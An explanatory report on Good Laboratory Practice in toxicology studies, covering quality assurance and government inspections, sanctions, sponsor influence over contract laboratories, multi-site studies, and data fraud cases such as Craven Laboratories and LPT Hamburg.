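### Three kinds of inspection

Study-based inspections follow a single study. Nobody can watch every task for 90 days, so the quality assurance unit inspects the critical phases, the activities on which the study's validity depends. In the feeding study, mixing the additive into the feed would be an obvious choice, because an error there affects every rat in the group. The unit chooses the phases, but OECD wants it to consult the study director or another scientist who knows the method. The person under inspection may therefore help choose what is inspected. This is hard to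 avoid, since an outsider may not know which step of a hormone test is the most delicate.

The quality assurance inspector has to be present in person, and the OECD accepts a video call only in exceptional situations. The inspector checks that the study plan and standard operating procedures are available, and that staff follow them and record the data properly. The quality assurance unit should inspect a new or unusual task in every study until the laboratory is used to it. A complicated task with a good track record may need fewer inspections than a simple one that nobody at the laboratory has done before.

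Process-based inspections cover routines that recur in many studies, such as dosing rats by stomach tube. One inspection counts for every study that uses the procedure. In a busy laboratory, some studies therefore go through their whole experimental phase without an inspection of their own. Some monitoring authorities, however, require the quality assurance unit to inspect part of the experimental work in every study. The main difficulty is knowing whether the inspector saw a typical day. A technician may take more care when someone is watching, or the most experienced one may happen to be on duty.

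Facility-based inspections cover what all studies share, such as animal rooms, equipment calibration, staff training, computer systems and the archive.

A laboratory may set the frequency of its inspections by risk, which the OECD defines as a combination of how likely a problem is, whether anyone would detect it, and how much it would affect the data. For example, technicians who label blood tubes by hand will sometimes mix them up. Having a second person check the labels makes mix-ups easier to detect, and using a barcode reader makes them less likely. In either case, the quality assurance unit can inspect that step less often and spend the time elsewhere.

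American drug companies sought similar freedom much earlier. In April 1981 their trade association petitioned FDA for relief from frequent inspections of repetitive work. FDA replied that its rules had never required the quality assurance unit to inspect every phase of a study, and that laboratories may have read them too strictly.

### Checking a sample of the figures

The quality assurance unit also inspects every final report that claims compliance with GLP. The OECD recommends waiting until all the raw data have been collected and the study director has dealt with the sponsor's comments, so that the unit checks something close to the final text. The laboratory must tell the unit about any later changes.

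Checking every figure may not be practical. In the feeding study, staff weigh 80 rats at the start and then once a week for 13 weeks, which produces 1,120 body weights in addition to the blood counts. OECD allows the unit to check a sample, provided that the unit's procedure specifies the sample size, how to select the sample and what to do if there are errors.

Suppose the quality assurance unit checks a random 10% of the weights in a report. If one weight is wrong, the unit has a 10% chance of finding it. If 11 are wrong, or about 1% of the total, the chance of finding at least one is about 69%. Such a sample will usually reveal careless copying but will miss most isolated errors. The instructions for dealing with errors matter as much as the sample size. If the unit found one of the 11 wrong weights and simply had it corrected, about ten would remain in the report. It would do better to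 check the rest of the table that contained the error.

Comparing the final report with the raw data will not reveal an invented weight if someone wrote the same false number in both. The quality assurance unit is more likely to discover it by watching the weighing.

### The signed statement

The quality assurance unit's statement in the final report identifies the study and lists the types and dates of inspections, the phases inspected, and the dates the unit reported the results to the study director and management. It also confirms that the report reflects the raw data. The OECD recommends that the unit sign only if it can support the study director's claim of compliance. A regulator may reject a study if the statement is incomplete, so the unit can put some pressure on a reluctant study director by withholding its signature.

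The quality assurance statement does not have to describe the findings. A reader might learn that someone inspected the feed mixing on 3 March and reported the results on 5 March, but not whether the feed was evenly mixed.

Even the facts in the statement can be wrong. According to Armstead, EPA inspectors in 2025 found quality assurance dates that did not match the reported ones, final reports that did not reflect the raw data, and laboratories where the quality assurance unit had failed to carry out inspections. Armstead did not say how often each fault occurred, but the faults show that a signed statement does not guarantee that anyone did the checks.

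### Why regulators seldom read the findings

Government inspectors do not routinely read the quality assurance unit's reports. At its 1979 briefings, FDA said that a company did not have to submit them, although it did have to declare departures from GLP. FDA expected the unit's reports to cover short-lived departures that the laboratory promptly corrected, and the company's compliance statement to cover those that persisted throughout a study.

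OECD takes a similar position. Inspectors may ask what the quality assurance unit inspected, when, and who did the inspection, and may check the training of its staff. Some authorities occasionally read the unit's reports to see whether it is doing its job or whether management acted on a serious problem. But they must never use the reports as "an easy way to identify inadequacies" in the laboratory or a study.

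The argument for keeping quality assurance reports confidential is that staff might write less down, or mention problems only in conversation, if they knew a government inspector would read the reports. If inspectors relied on the reports, laboratories with diligent quality assurance units would also look worse than those whose units missed problems.

Keeping internal quality assurance reports confidential may deny government inspectors the best evidence of what went wrong in a study. An inspector with a few days on site might never find the same fault alone. Confidentiality also protects managers who ignore their own staff's warnings. OECD's exception partly answers these objections. Because the quality assurance unit must record the date of each inspection, a government inspector can pick one and ask what management did about the result. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it works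 only if inspectors ask.

### How a laboratory comes to be inspected

FDA inspectors follow the agency's *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025), which describes two types of inspection. Surveillance inspections are routine, and the FDA aims to carry out one at each laboratory about every two years. Directed inspections have a particular purpose, such as verifying a critical study behind a pending application, looking into suspicious data or returning to a laboratory that did badly in its last inspection. The FDA centres that review the products, such as the one for drugs, decide which laboratories to inspect.

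*Pesticide Safety* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how EPA chose laboratories to inspect. A computer program scored laboratories by the time since their last inspection, the severity of earlier findings and the number of studies they had done for EPA. Staff then tried to choose laboratories close to each other to save on travel. In February 2013, for example, they inspected five in Oregon. EPA could also inspect a laboratory after an anonymous tip or a request from its pesticide reviewers or a foreign government.

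FDA tells its investigators to arrive at commercial laboratories without notice unless the centre that ordered the inspection decides otherwise. EPA gave laboratories ten days' notice, according to GAO. Armstead advises laboratories to use the time before an EPA visit to rehearse the inspection, check the reports and raw data for problems, and have sponsors send any records they hold. He also warns against offering inspectors meals or gifts. Notice is useful when the records and staff are in different places, as they often are in field trials. But it gives a dishonest laboratory time to prepare, which is a good reason for FDA's approach.

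### Inside the laboratory

An FDA investigator leads the inspection team, which may include a scientist from an FDA centre. The team asks for an organisation chart and a floor plan, and has staff point out any areas not used for GLP work. It checks whether managers, study directors and the quality assurance unit do what the rules require. For example, it uses the master schedule to see whether one study director is running too many studies at once. If the laboratory handles its data by computer, the team finds out who validated the system, and watches and interviews the people who use it. The team treats full-time on-site contractors the same as employees, though they may not appear on the organisation chart.

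The team also uses the master schedule to choose which studies to examine, unless the centre has already named them. It gets a list of all studies since the last inspection or for the past two years, or the whole schedule if the laboratory has never been inspected. FDA prefers studies that matter most for safety, such as those on cancer or reproduction, and studies that together involve every part of the laboratory. Investigators also look into several studies marked as outside GLP, because the exemption depends on a study's purpose and a laboratory could hide a poor safety study by calling it exploratory.

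For a study still under way, inspectors get the study plan and time their tour to see the work being done. For a finished study, they accompany staff, if possible, to fetch the data from the archive, which shows whether the laboratory can find its own records. They then compare the final report with the raw data, as the quality assurance unit should already have done.

In April 2012, EPA inspectors began auditing studies in their own offices before travelling to the laboratory, which made visits shorter and cheaper. On site, they still toured the building, chose one or two recent or current studies from the master schedule, and watched someone carry out a procedure to check that the person followed the SOP and had the right training.

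### Observations and classification

FDA investigators record significant faults on Form FDA 483. According to FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, common faults at GLP laboratories include missing SOPs, equipment that was not properly calibrated, and study directors who had not made sure that all data were recorded accurately. Another is a quality assurance unit that failed in its duty to check whether staff had departed from the study plan without permission.

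FDA later puts each inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the agency sees no need for a response. "Voluntary action indicated" means it found faults but leaves the laboratory to correct them. "Official action indicated" means it found faults serious enough for the agency to act, often with a warning letter. FDA usually inspects such a laboratory again within six months of its reply to the letter.

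EPA uses similar classes: no deficiencies, minor deviations, and major or significant violations. A second inspector reviews the report, and EPA sends the results to both the laboratory and the company that submitted the study. If a serious violation may have affected a study's validity, the inspection office also informs the pesticide reviewers, who decide whether they can still rely on the data.

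### Facility inspections and study audits

FDA and EPA usually combine a facility inspection with a study audit. The facility inspection covers how the laboratory works now, including its staff, rooms, equipment, procedures and quality assurance. The study audit checks whether the records support a particular report. When FDA audits a study for EPA, for instance, it tells its investigators to determine whether the report accurately reflects the raw data and whether errors or bad practices affected the testing.

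A laboratory can do well in a facility inspection and badly in a study audit, or the reverse. Suppose a careless study director ran a feeding study there three years ago and has since left. The new director has trained the staff and replaced the balances, so a facility inspection goes well, but an audit of the old study finds that a third of the weighing sheets are missing. Or the old study may have been excellent and the laboratory may have declined since. A regulator deciding whether to trust a particular report needs the audit, while a company choosing a laboratory for its next study would learn more from the facility inspection.

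A laboratory's good standing is only limited evidence that any particular study was done properly. Inspectors audit a few studies and check the laboratory's general condition, but people then treat its other studies as if inspectors had approved them too. Several frauds took place in laboratories that had passed their inspections.

### Sanctions

The mildest serious sanction is to reject a single study. The company that sponsored the study then has to repeat it, provide other evidence or give up the product use it was meant to support. The sponsor can bear much of the cost even if the laboratory made the mistake.

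From fiscal 2008 to 2012, EPA inspectors referred 73 studies from 26 laboratories to the agency's pesticide reviewers. GAO found that by March 2014 the reviewers had asked companies to repeat 26 of the studies. They had rejected another four, and the companies had cancelled or suspended the registrations concerned. Twenty needed no action, and 23 were still under review.

In the previous five years, EPA had not denied or revoked any registration because of an inspection. Officials said that a single study rarely decides a registration, since some pesticides have more than 30 supporting studies. They still thought inspections deterred fraud, and said that some companies had withdrawn studies as soon as they heard an inspector was coming. Those withdrawals support the officials' view, but they also suggest that some companies had submitted studies they did not expect to pass an inspection.

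FDA's heaviest sanction for a laboratory is disqualification. Its 1978 regulation sets three conditions, all of which must be met:

- The laboratory failed to comply with one or more of the rules.
- The failure adversely affected the validity of its studies.
- Lesser measures, such as warnings or the rejection of individual studies, have not brought the laboratory into compliance or probably would not.

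The laboratory can ask for a hearing before it is disqualified. FDA does not consider any study the laboratory begins afterward unless the agency reinstates it. The agency may also presume that earlier studies are unacceptable until the companies relying on them show otherwise. That presumption could affect dozens of products from companies that did nothing wrong, which may be why the third condition makes disqualification a last resort. A laboratory with untidy records but sound data would not meet the second condition.

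FDA's yearly figures do not include disqualifications, but there were probably few, since only ten GLP inspections were classed as "official action" from fiscal 2020 to 2024, and none of those were in 2024. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports ten warning letters in 2025 from the whole FDA programme that monitors research. All ten went to doctors and others who run trials on people, so GLP laboratories received none.

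A laboratory cannot escape these sanctions by keeping inspectors out. If it refuses an inspection, FDA will not count the study in support of an application, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. Under the regulation, the company must still submit the results if the law otherwise requires it. Without that provision, a company with an alarming result could arrange for the laboratory to refuse inspection and then leave the study out of its application.

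Congress spelled out FDA's inspection powers in a 2022 law. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) explains that laboratories must give inspectors access to paper and electronic records and to the computer systems that hold them. Inspections must still take place at reasonable times and within reasonable limits.

### How many laboratories inspectors reach

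The German programme is one of the largest, with 143 laboratories in Germany and three abroad. Sixteen state authorities and a federal office monitor them and have carried out almost 2,000 inspections since August 1990, according to BfR's *Over 35 years of good laboratory practice (GLP) in Germany* (2026). That is about 55 inspections a year, or roughly one every two and a half years for each current laboratory, though the real interval may differ because the number of laboratories may have changed.

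The table compares it with the American programmes.

| Programme and period | Inspections | Results or coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1976 to fiscal 1982 | 710 | 72% few or no substantial departures, 23% minor to significant, 4% major |
| FDA, fiscal 2020 to 2024 | 155 | 59% no action, 35% voluntary action, 6% official action |
| EPA, fiscal 2009 to 2013 | 345 | 4 to 6% of about 1,400 eligible laboratories each year |
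| EPA, fiscal 2025 | 70 | Findings at 25 laboratories or field sites |
| Germany, August 1990 to July 2026 | Almost 2,000 | 146 laboratories in the programme in 2026 |

The two sets of FDA results look similar, although the agency defined the classes differently and the recent figures cover far fewer inspections. In the early period, FDA had 475 laboratories on its list and evaluated about 100 inspections a year. From 2020 to 2024 it classified an average of 31 a year, which would be enough to visit about 62 laboratories every two years. The 2024 total of 44 would be enough for 88. The metrics do not include the number of laboratories that now do GLP work for FDA, so they do not show whether the agency meets its two-year aim.

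FDA paused routine visits during the pandemic, which explains part of the fall. In those five years it also carried out 31 remote assessments of GLP laboratories, by video or by reviewing records, but it does not consider these equivalent to inspections. FDA's food centre accounted for only three of the 155 inspections, so FDA was unlikely to inspect a laboratory that tested only food additives, as in the feeding study.

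EPA inspects more sites but has many more to cover. From fiscal 2009 to 2013, its inspection staff fell from eight to four and its inspection budget from about $1.4 million to $700,000. Inspections still rose from 64 to 79, after a low of 51 in 2011. EPA did this by choosing laboratories near each other and auditing studies in the office, so the higher number partly reflects shorter visits. By January 2026, EPA had three inspectors.

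EPA has disputed the industry's estimate of how many sites it needs to cover and put the number closer to 1,200, according to The Hill's *Crop industry wants EPA to boost lab inspections for pesticide research*. At 70 inspections a year, visiting each site once would take about 17 years. EPA audited 179 studies in fiscal 2025. Companies submitted more than 7,000 pesticide studies every year from 2009 to 2013, so if the number is still similar, EPA audits two or three in every hundred.

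EPA inspected few laboratories, and flaws in its database made it harder to choose those most in need of inspection. GAO found that addresses were incomplete for 23% of the laboratories in the database. The laboratory with the second-highest priority in fiscal 2013 shared an identification number with four others in four different states. EPA said that its staff corrected such problems by hand, and GAO accepted that they might eventually reach the right laboratories, though less efficiently. Bill Jordan, a former head of EPA's pesticide office, told The Hill that inspectors had kept up with suspicious reports referred to them, but he did not know how well they had done routine inspections.

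FDA and EPA also inspected some of the same laboratories while leaving many others uninspected. Between fiscal 2005 and 2012, they made 170 inspections of 37 laboratories that both visited. In 38 cases, both went to the same laboratory in the same year. They had once coordinated their plans, but their formal agreement ended in 2004 and their regular meetings in 2007. FDA's parent department pointed out that a second visit is sometimes necessary, for example to check that a laboratory has corrected a violation. EPA disagreed that the inspections were duplicative, but both it and the department agreed that the agencies should share more information.

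More money would also help. Seventeen EU countries charged fees for GLP inspections in 2014, but EPA did not. That March, EPA's inspector general found that the agency had not reviewed all its programmes to see whether it should charge for them. Eight of the 12 laboratories and pesticide makers that GAO asked about fees supported them, mostly because they hoped for more frequent inspections.

Inspections also came too late to affect most decisions. EPA has between 3 and 24 months to decide on a pesticide application, depending on its type. In referred cases with completed reviews, an average of 26 months passed from the start of the inspection to the end of the review. A pesticide could therefore be on sale for a long time before anyone decided that one of its safety studies was unreliable.

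### How countries check each other's inspectors

A Canadian regulator has to accept data from a Belgian laboratory its staff have never visited, so it needs some assurance about the Belgian inspectors. Under the MAD system, countries take turns evaluating each other's monitoring programmes. A visiting team watches the inspectors at work and reports to the OECD's working group on GLP. The process is similar when a country joins the system.

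Having countries evaluate each other's inspection programmes is much cheaper than having every country inspect every laboratory. It also gives governments a reason to take inspection seriously, because a country's laboratories can find it harder to sell their services abroad if its programme fails. But the evaluators are officials of countries that will be evaluated in turn, so they may be reluctant to fail a colleague's programme. They also judge the inspectors, and can see only a few of the laboratories.

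Countries also cooperate on individual inspections. FDA investigators may join an inspection in another OECD country, where the local authority generally leads the team. A foreign government can ask EPA to inspect an American laboratory whose study it has received.

A successful national evaluation is not always enough for a study to be accepted under MAD. According to EPA documents, the country must also have an active monitoring programme that has inspected the laboratory. Many American pesticide laboratories could not meet the inspection requirement. An OECD official told GAO that most countries in the system inspect their laboratories every two years, while some American laboratories had never been inspected.

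According to a senior employee of a US laboratory, the Netherlands rejected an American study in 2011 because EPA had not inspected the contract laboratory that conducted it. EPA had already received the same study, but a laboratory in Europe had to repeat the work. EPA changed its procedures in 2012, partly because OECD and the industry had raised concerns about how few inspections it carried out. One laboratory told GAO that it might stop GLP work because customers wanted proof of an inspection and EPA had never inspected it.

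## Sponsors, contract laboratories and studies at several sites

The company that makes a food additive may pay for the feeding study without doing any of the work. A contract laboratory might keep the rats, while another laboratory in a different country measures the hormones in their blood. If the blood samples spoil, each of the three could blame another. GLP is meant to prevent this by putting one study director in charge of all the work, wherever it takes place. The sponsor also has duties, but they are less clearly defined.

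### The sponsor's duties

The experts who revised the OECD Principles in the 1990s could not agree on whether to include a section on sponsors, so OECD published its advice separately in *The Role and Responsibilities of the Sponsor* (1998). A sponsor should understand the Principles, tell the laboratory that the study has to follow them, and make sure that the laboratory can do so. OECD does not let sponsors rely solely on a laboratory's assurances. The sponsor can visit before and during the study, or ask the national monitoring authority about the laboratory's standing. It should also warn the laboratory of any known dangers of the test item.

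How much a sponsor has to check depends on the laboratory. In 1979 FDA described two cases. In the first, the contract laboratory follows GLP and has a working quality assurance unit. The sponsor then has to satisfy itself that the laboratory's staff, premises, equipment and procedures are adequate, and so are the unit's methods. It reviews the final report for consistency and accuracy, but does not need to audit it because the laboratory has already done so.

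In the second case, the contract laboratory has no quality assurance unit. The sponsor must then perform all the unit's functions, including the audit of the final report, and do whatever is needed to bring the laboratory into compliance. This arrangement let small specialists take part in GLP studies. For instance, FDA told the director of a contract pathology laboratory that either he or his client had to have a quality assurance unit. But the company with the most to gain from a good result is then checking the work, which OECD now regards as a possible conflict of interest. If a laboratory cannot avoid this arrangement, the study plan has to justify it, and the laboratory's management should formally appoint the sponsor's inspector.

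FDA and OECD also describe the sponsor's responsibility differently. FDA said in 1979 that whoever submits the application is ultimately responsible for a study's quality and integrity. OECD says the study director is ultimately responsible for the study's scientific validity, while the sponsor decides whether to seek approval for the product. These positions probably conflict less than they seem to, since FDA was explaining whom it would hold accountable for an application, and OECD was trying to keep the sponsor from deciding what the study shows.

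### One study director and several sites

Under guidance from OECD (2002), a study at several sites is still a single study, with one study plan, one study director and one final report. FDA took the same view in 1979, when a questioner described a study in which Company B implanted a material in animals and sent the tissues back to Company A for analysis. FDA considered both companies test facilities, but only Company A could appoint the study director. The scientist in charge of the animals at Company B would write a report to be included in the final report.

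The study director therefore does not have to work where the animals are. If distance, time zones or language make it impractical to supervise a site, the management there appoints a principal investigator to run that phase of the study. OECD's advice to the director on keeping in touch includes sending test messages to check email addresses and considering whether a rural field station has a telephone signal.

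The principal investigator makes sure the phase follows GLP but cannot approve or change the study plan, or approve the final report. If the hormone laboratory wants to use a different method from the one in the plan, its principal investigator has to ask the study director to sign an amendment. The principal investigator also needs the director's written permission to throw away specimens during the study.

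Each site usually has its own quality assurance staff, and the main laboratory's management names one unit as the lead. The table shows how the work is divided.

| Task | Main laboratory | Remote site |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan | The study director approves the plan and any amendments | The principal investigator agrees in writing to follow it |
| Deviations | The study director acknowledges them and assesses their effect on the study | Staff document them, and the principal investigator acknowledges and reports them |
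| Quality assurance | The lead unit checks the study plan and inspects the final report | The local unit inspects the work and the principal investigator's contribution |
| Final report | The study director signs for the validity of all the data | The principal investigator supplies results and a written assurance of compliance |

The local quality assurance unit sends its findings to the principal investigator, the managers of both laboratories, the study director and the lead unit. With so many recipients, it is harder for one manager to suppress a finding. The lead unit has to make sure that inspections at the remote site are adequate, but it can do this by corresponding with the local unit and may never visit. Without visiting, it cannot easily judge whether the local unit is independent.

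### A freezer failure at the remote site

Suppose the additive's maker hires a contract laboratory to run the 90-day study, and a separate hormone laboratory analyses the rats' blood serum. The study director works at the contract laboratory, and the hormone laboratory has a principal investigator. The study plan requires the serum to stay below −60°C until analysis.

On Saturday 20 June 2026, a freezer at the hormone laboratory warms to −15°C for 11 hours. It holds the samples from the 20 high-dose rats. The other 60 samples are in another freezer and are unaffected. On Monday a technician discovers the fault while reading the temperature log, records the times, temperatures and sample numbers, and signs the entry. The principal investigator acknowledges the deviation and reports it to the study director the same day.

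The study director must work out how this affects the whole study. One of the hormones is thyroxine, which the thyroid gland produces. If some of it broke down in the warm freezer, only the high-dose results would be too low, which could look like an effect of the additive. The director asks the hormone laboratory to keep some spare rat serum at −15°C for 11 hours and compare it with serum that stayed cold. The plan did not include this test, so the director signs an amendment.

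The spare serum loses 3% of its thyroxine. In the study, thyroxine averages 50 nanomoles per litre in the control group and 40 in the high-dose group, which is 20% lower. Correcting the high-dose figure for a 3% loss gives 40 ÷ 0.97, or about 41.2, still about 18% below the controls. The loss in the freezer accounts for little of the difference, so the director keeps the measured figures in the report.

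The principal investigator's signed report describes the failure and how far the phase complied with GLP. The hormone laboratory's quality assurance unit inspects this report and adds a statement. In the final report, the study director describes the deviation and the extra test, and explains why the thyroxine results are still usable. The lead quality assurance unit checks that the final report properly incorporates the hormone laboratory's contribution. A regulator can then see which 20 samples got warm, and an inspector can trace them to the temperature log.

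The study director might never learn of the failure if the principal investigator called the sponsor instead and they agreed that it was not worth mentioning. OECD says that a site and a sponsor must avoid communicating directly about the study without the director. Inspectors would have difficulty detecting the call, but they could still find the temperature log.

Sometimes the sponsor is also the remote site. Drug companies often measure their own drug in the animals' blood because they know the molecule best. Their analysts then work under a study director at the laboratory the company is paying. The director may visit the analysts and the lead quality assurance unit may inspect them, but a contractor might hesitate to criticise a customer.

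A sponsor can also order the animal work, the blood analysis and the calculations as three separate studies. Each study has its own director, but no director is responsible for the whole, so the sponsor is responsible for the integrity of the assembled package. The plans and reports must refer to each other so that inspectors can reconstruct the work. Some regulators may not accept a safety study in this form.

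### What the sponsor may do, and what the laboratory must record

OECD's *Position Paper Regarding Possible Influence of Sponsors on Conclusions of GLP Studies* (2020), No. 21 in its series on GLP, addresses the pressure a paying customer can put on a laboratory. A contract laboratory may also want to please its customer without being asked, as might an AI evaluator paid by a developer. OECD strongly recommends that the study director and the sponsor's representative be different people. It otherwise prohibits little and mostly asks laboratories to record what the sponsor did.

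| What the sponsor may do | What OECD advises the laboratory to do |
|---|---|
| Comment on the draft report | Keep the relevant correspondence, the drafts or both, and have quality assurance audit the report after the changes |
| Delay its comments | Set a deadline in advance, after which the study director issues the report without them |
| Choose the site that analyses the samples | Keep its communications with the site, and leave the study director in control |
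| Send its own staff to carry out a procedure | Treat them as study staff, and describe their part in the study plan and final report |
| Stop the study or remove its GLP status | Keep the sponsor's reasons, and mark the change on the master schedule |
| Ask to reopen a finished report to add or reanalyse data | Refuse except in unusual circumstances, such as a regulator's request |

The sponsor has good reason to read a draft because it may notice errors that the laboratory would miss. But OECD does not limit the sponsor's comments to factual errors, so the sponsor may also object to the conclusions. The study director can reject the objection, but the laboratory could then lose its next contract.

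In 1979 FDA did not require laboratories to keep draft reports, although it might audit any that still existed. OECD's recommendation to keep comments on drafts is an improvement, because under it Monsanto's request to change "slightly tumorigenic" would go into the study file, where an inspector could find it. The regulator's toxicologists would still see only the final wording, unless somebody audited the study. Because this is only a recommendation, a laboratory that threw the comments away might not breach the Principles.

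The OECD concluded that the GLP Principles and guidance did "not sufficiently" cover sponsors' influence on the outcome of studies.

### Disagreements between pathologists

The rules on correspondence are stricter for pathology, where a change of opinion can alter a study's result. Most regulators expect a second pathologist to review some of the slides, although GLP does not require it. The sponsor may choose this reviewer and may want someone who has seen the test item's effects in earlier studies. That experience is useful, but choosing the reviewer also gives the sponsor some influence over the findings.

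OECD's *Guidance on the GLP Requirements for Peer Review of Histopathology* (2014) tells laboratories to keep all correspondence between the sponsor, the laboratory and the reviewer about the evaluation of the peer-reviewed slides, including minutes of teleconferences. OECD explained in 2017 that it meant any communication needed to reconstruct how the pathologists selected and reviewed the slides, including discussion of preliminary findings. If Calandra had telephoned a reviewer about the testicular lesions Gordon found, the file should contain a record of the call.

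The reviewer's notes on individual slides do not normally have to stay in the file, so an inspector may be able to read the discussion but not the reviewer's first impressions. FDA's draft guidance, quoted in RAPS's *Pathology peer review in toxicology studies*, addressed this by having the reviewer document a disagreement before discussing it with the study pathologist. FDA issued its final guidance, *Pathology Peer Review in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies*, in December 2021.

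If the study pathologist and the reviewing pathologist cannot agree, an independent expert or a panel may settle the disagreement, and the final report must give the panel's conclusions. When the review happens after the study pathologist has finished, the final report must also explain any significant change of interpretation. When the two work at the same time, the report need only present the agreed findings, so a reader might never learn that they had disagreed about the lowest harmful dose.

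The reviewer may also work outside any GLP laboratory. RQA, a British association of quality assurance professionals, has described a trend of sponsors leaving the monitoring programmes for their pathology work. OECD allows such reviews because the best expert may not work in a GLP laboratory, but the study plan and final report must justify the choice. The study director must also be satisfied that the reviewer handles the slides and records properly.

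### Decisions that stay with the sponsor

The sponsor still chooses the laboratory. It can also influence the study's design, since it usually knows the test item best, and some countries require it to approve the study plan. A sponsor could propose a low top dose or an insensitive strain of rat. The study director might object, and a regulator might later reject the study, but the laboratory could carry out the plan in full compliance with GLP.

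The sponsor can also order another study. In the example, the additive's maker might respond to the fall in thyroxine by hiring a second laboratory to repeat the work with a different strain. The first study would remain on the first laboratory's master schedule, but an inspector at the second laboratory would have no reason to check it. The law governing the company's application determines whether it must give the regulator both reports. OECD's position paper covers influence on studies that a sponsor has already ordered, and sets no limit on how many it may order.

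### FDA's proposed rule of 2016

FDA wrote its 1978 regulation on the assumption that most of a study takes place in one laboratory. In December 2010 the agency asked for advice on changing it, listing nine subjects, including multi-site studies and sponsors' responsibilities. It received about 90 comments, and many commenters asked for a clear division of responsibilities when a study has several contracts and subcontracts.

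In August 2016, FDA proposed a "GLP Quality System", which it defined as the organisation, responsibilities, procedures, processes and resources for managing quality in a study. FDA thought the existing rules did too little to hold managers accountable, and the proposal would have given management ultimate responsibility for the system. Laboratories would have needed SOPs for writing and maintaining SOPs, and for periodically assessing the quality system.

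For multi-site studies, FDA proposed redefining a testing facility, revising people's roles to fit the new definition, and requiring a single final report. It tried to follow OECD's guidance where possible. The proposal would also have let FDA disqualify any person who conducted a phase of a study, not only testing facilities, so a hormone laboratory that falsified its results could have been disqualified.

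FDA also wanted more from sponsors because its inspectors could reach only a limited number of laboratories. It looked to sponsors and laboratory managers to help ensure that the data were reliable. This is close to the position it took in 1979 and has the same weakness, which is that a sponsor has less reason to question data that favour its product.

The industry had asked for modern rules but disliked some of those FDA proposed. BIO (2017), the American biotechnology trade association, recalled that it had applauded FDA's initiative in 2011. FDA extended the comment period in October 2016, and by January 2017 Pfizer, Novartis and more than 170 others had criticised the proposal or asked for clarification, according to *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations* (Brennan, 2017).

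FDA never issued a final rule. By August 2024 the proposal was missing from the printed regulatory agenda of HHS, FDA's parent department. Its absence was only weak evidence that the proposal had been dropped, because the printed agenda lists only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses. HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) announced the withdrawal.

In April 2026 FDA asked for comments on the record-keeping that Part 58 already requires, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026). The next agenda, published that summer, contained 43 proposed FDA rules. Eglovitch described only some of them, and none of those concerned GLP. The 1978 regulation, with its later amendments, was therefore still in force in late 2026, and it still does not provide for a principal investigator. An American laboratory that runs one phase of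 a study has to look to OECD's guidance for a description of the principal investigator's job.

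## Data fraud in laboratories that worked under Good Laboratory Practice

Sponsors, quality assurance units and government inspectors all rely on records that the laboratory's own staff produce. Since the GLP rules were introduced, staff at several laboratories have falsified those records or been credibly accused of doing so. Some of these cases are weaker evidence about GLP than others, because in one the rules had only just begun to apply and in another the authorities had not confirmed the allegations.

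### Craven Laboratories

Craven Laboratories was a contract laboratory in Texas that measured pesticide residues in food. In a residue study, workers spray a crop, harvest it and send samples to a chemist, who measures how much pesticide is left. EPA uses the results to set tolerances, the legal limits for each pesticide in each food. If the reported residues are too low, the agency will underestimate how much of the pesticide people eat.

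In the summer of 1990, a whistleblower reported that staff were using "tricks" to falsify pesticide tests, according to the US Department of Justice's *Laboratories' Owner Sentenced to Prison for Falsifying Pesticide Tests* (1994). The tests covered as many as 20 pesticides in more than 50 common foods. EPA said employees had systematically falsified notebooks and rigged the testing equipment, according to Turf Grass Trends' *EPA to place emphasis on enforcement*.

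The Justice Department did not describe the tricks, but someone could rig such a measurement by mislabelling the standard, a solution of known strength that chemists use to calibrate the instrument. Suppose the label says 1 milligram per litre but the solution contains 2. If an extract from a tomato gives half the signal of the standard, the chemist will report 0.5 milligrams per litre, although the extract contains 1. The printout, the notebook and the final report would all show the same wrong figure.

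EPA's original GLP standards of 1983 covered studies of health effects but not residue chemistry. A revision published in August 1989 extended them to residue studies, among others, and took effect that October. GLP had therefore applied to residue studies for less than a year when the whistleblower came forward. The Justice Department did not say when the fraud began. If it had gone on for several years, most of the false studies were done before GLP applied to them, and the case is poor evidence that GLP fails to prevent fraud.

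Fourteen employees of Craven Laboratories, charged in 1992, pleaded guilty. The owner, Don Allen Craven, pleaded guilty in December 1993, four days into his trial. In February 1994 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The company received a fine of about $15.5 million and five years' probation, and the court ordered more than $3.7 million in restitution. The employees received probation, weekend jail terms or community service, with fines of $10,000 to $30,000. The written court record is thin, and the Fifth Circuit's ruling on an earlier appeal, *United States v. Craven Laboratories* (1993), consists of the single word "affirmed".

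The false tests cost the laboratory's clients about $15 million. The clients, which the Justice Department described as victims, included Monsanto, DuPont, BASF and at least eight other companies. By the time of the sentencing, EPA had replaced some of the studies and was still replacing others. EPA said the food supply had not been compromised, but gave no comparison of the old and new results.

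Akarinohon's *Craven Laboratories*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives a different account of the discovery, in which a pesticide industry task force noticed irregularities and EPA then began to investigate. According to the article, the studies of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup were repeated. The article is a weaker source than the Justice Department, but both accounts could be true. In both, someone other than a government inspector discovered the fraud.

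### The Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology

The Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT) in Hamburg was a family-owned contract laboratory that tested drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals on animals. In 2019 an employee took photographs and video there. *Shocking levels of animal suffering found at European Laboratory*, by Cruelty Free International, one of the two campaign groups behind the investigation, describes footage of bleeding dogs and abused monkeys. Williams's *German Lab Faces Criminal Charges After Undercover Investigation* reports that someone had lodged a complaint with a state prosecutor by mid-October.

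That month the German television programme FAKT also accused the laboratory of falsifying data. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Dangerous Confidence in "Good Laboratory Practice"* (2020) cites reports that staff had manipulated GLP studies since 2005. According to PAN Europe (2020), the alleged methods included replacing dead animals with living ones and relabelling tumours as inflammation. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and PAN Europe against pesticides, and PAN Europe wrote as if the fraud had already been proved.

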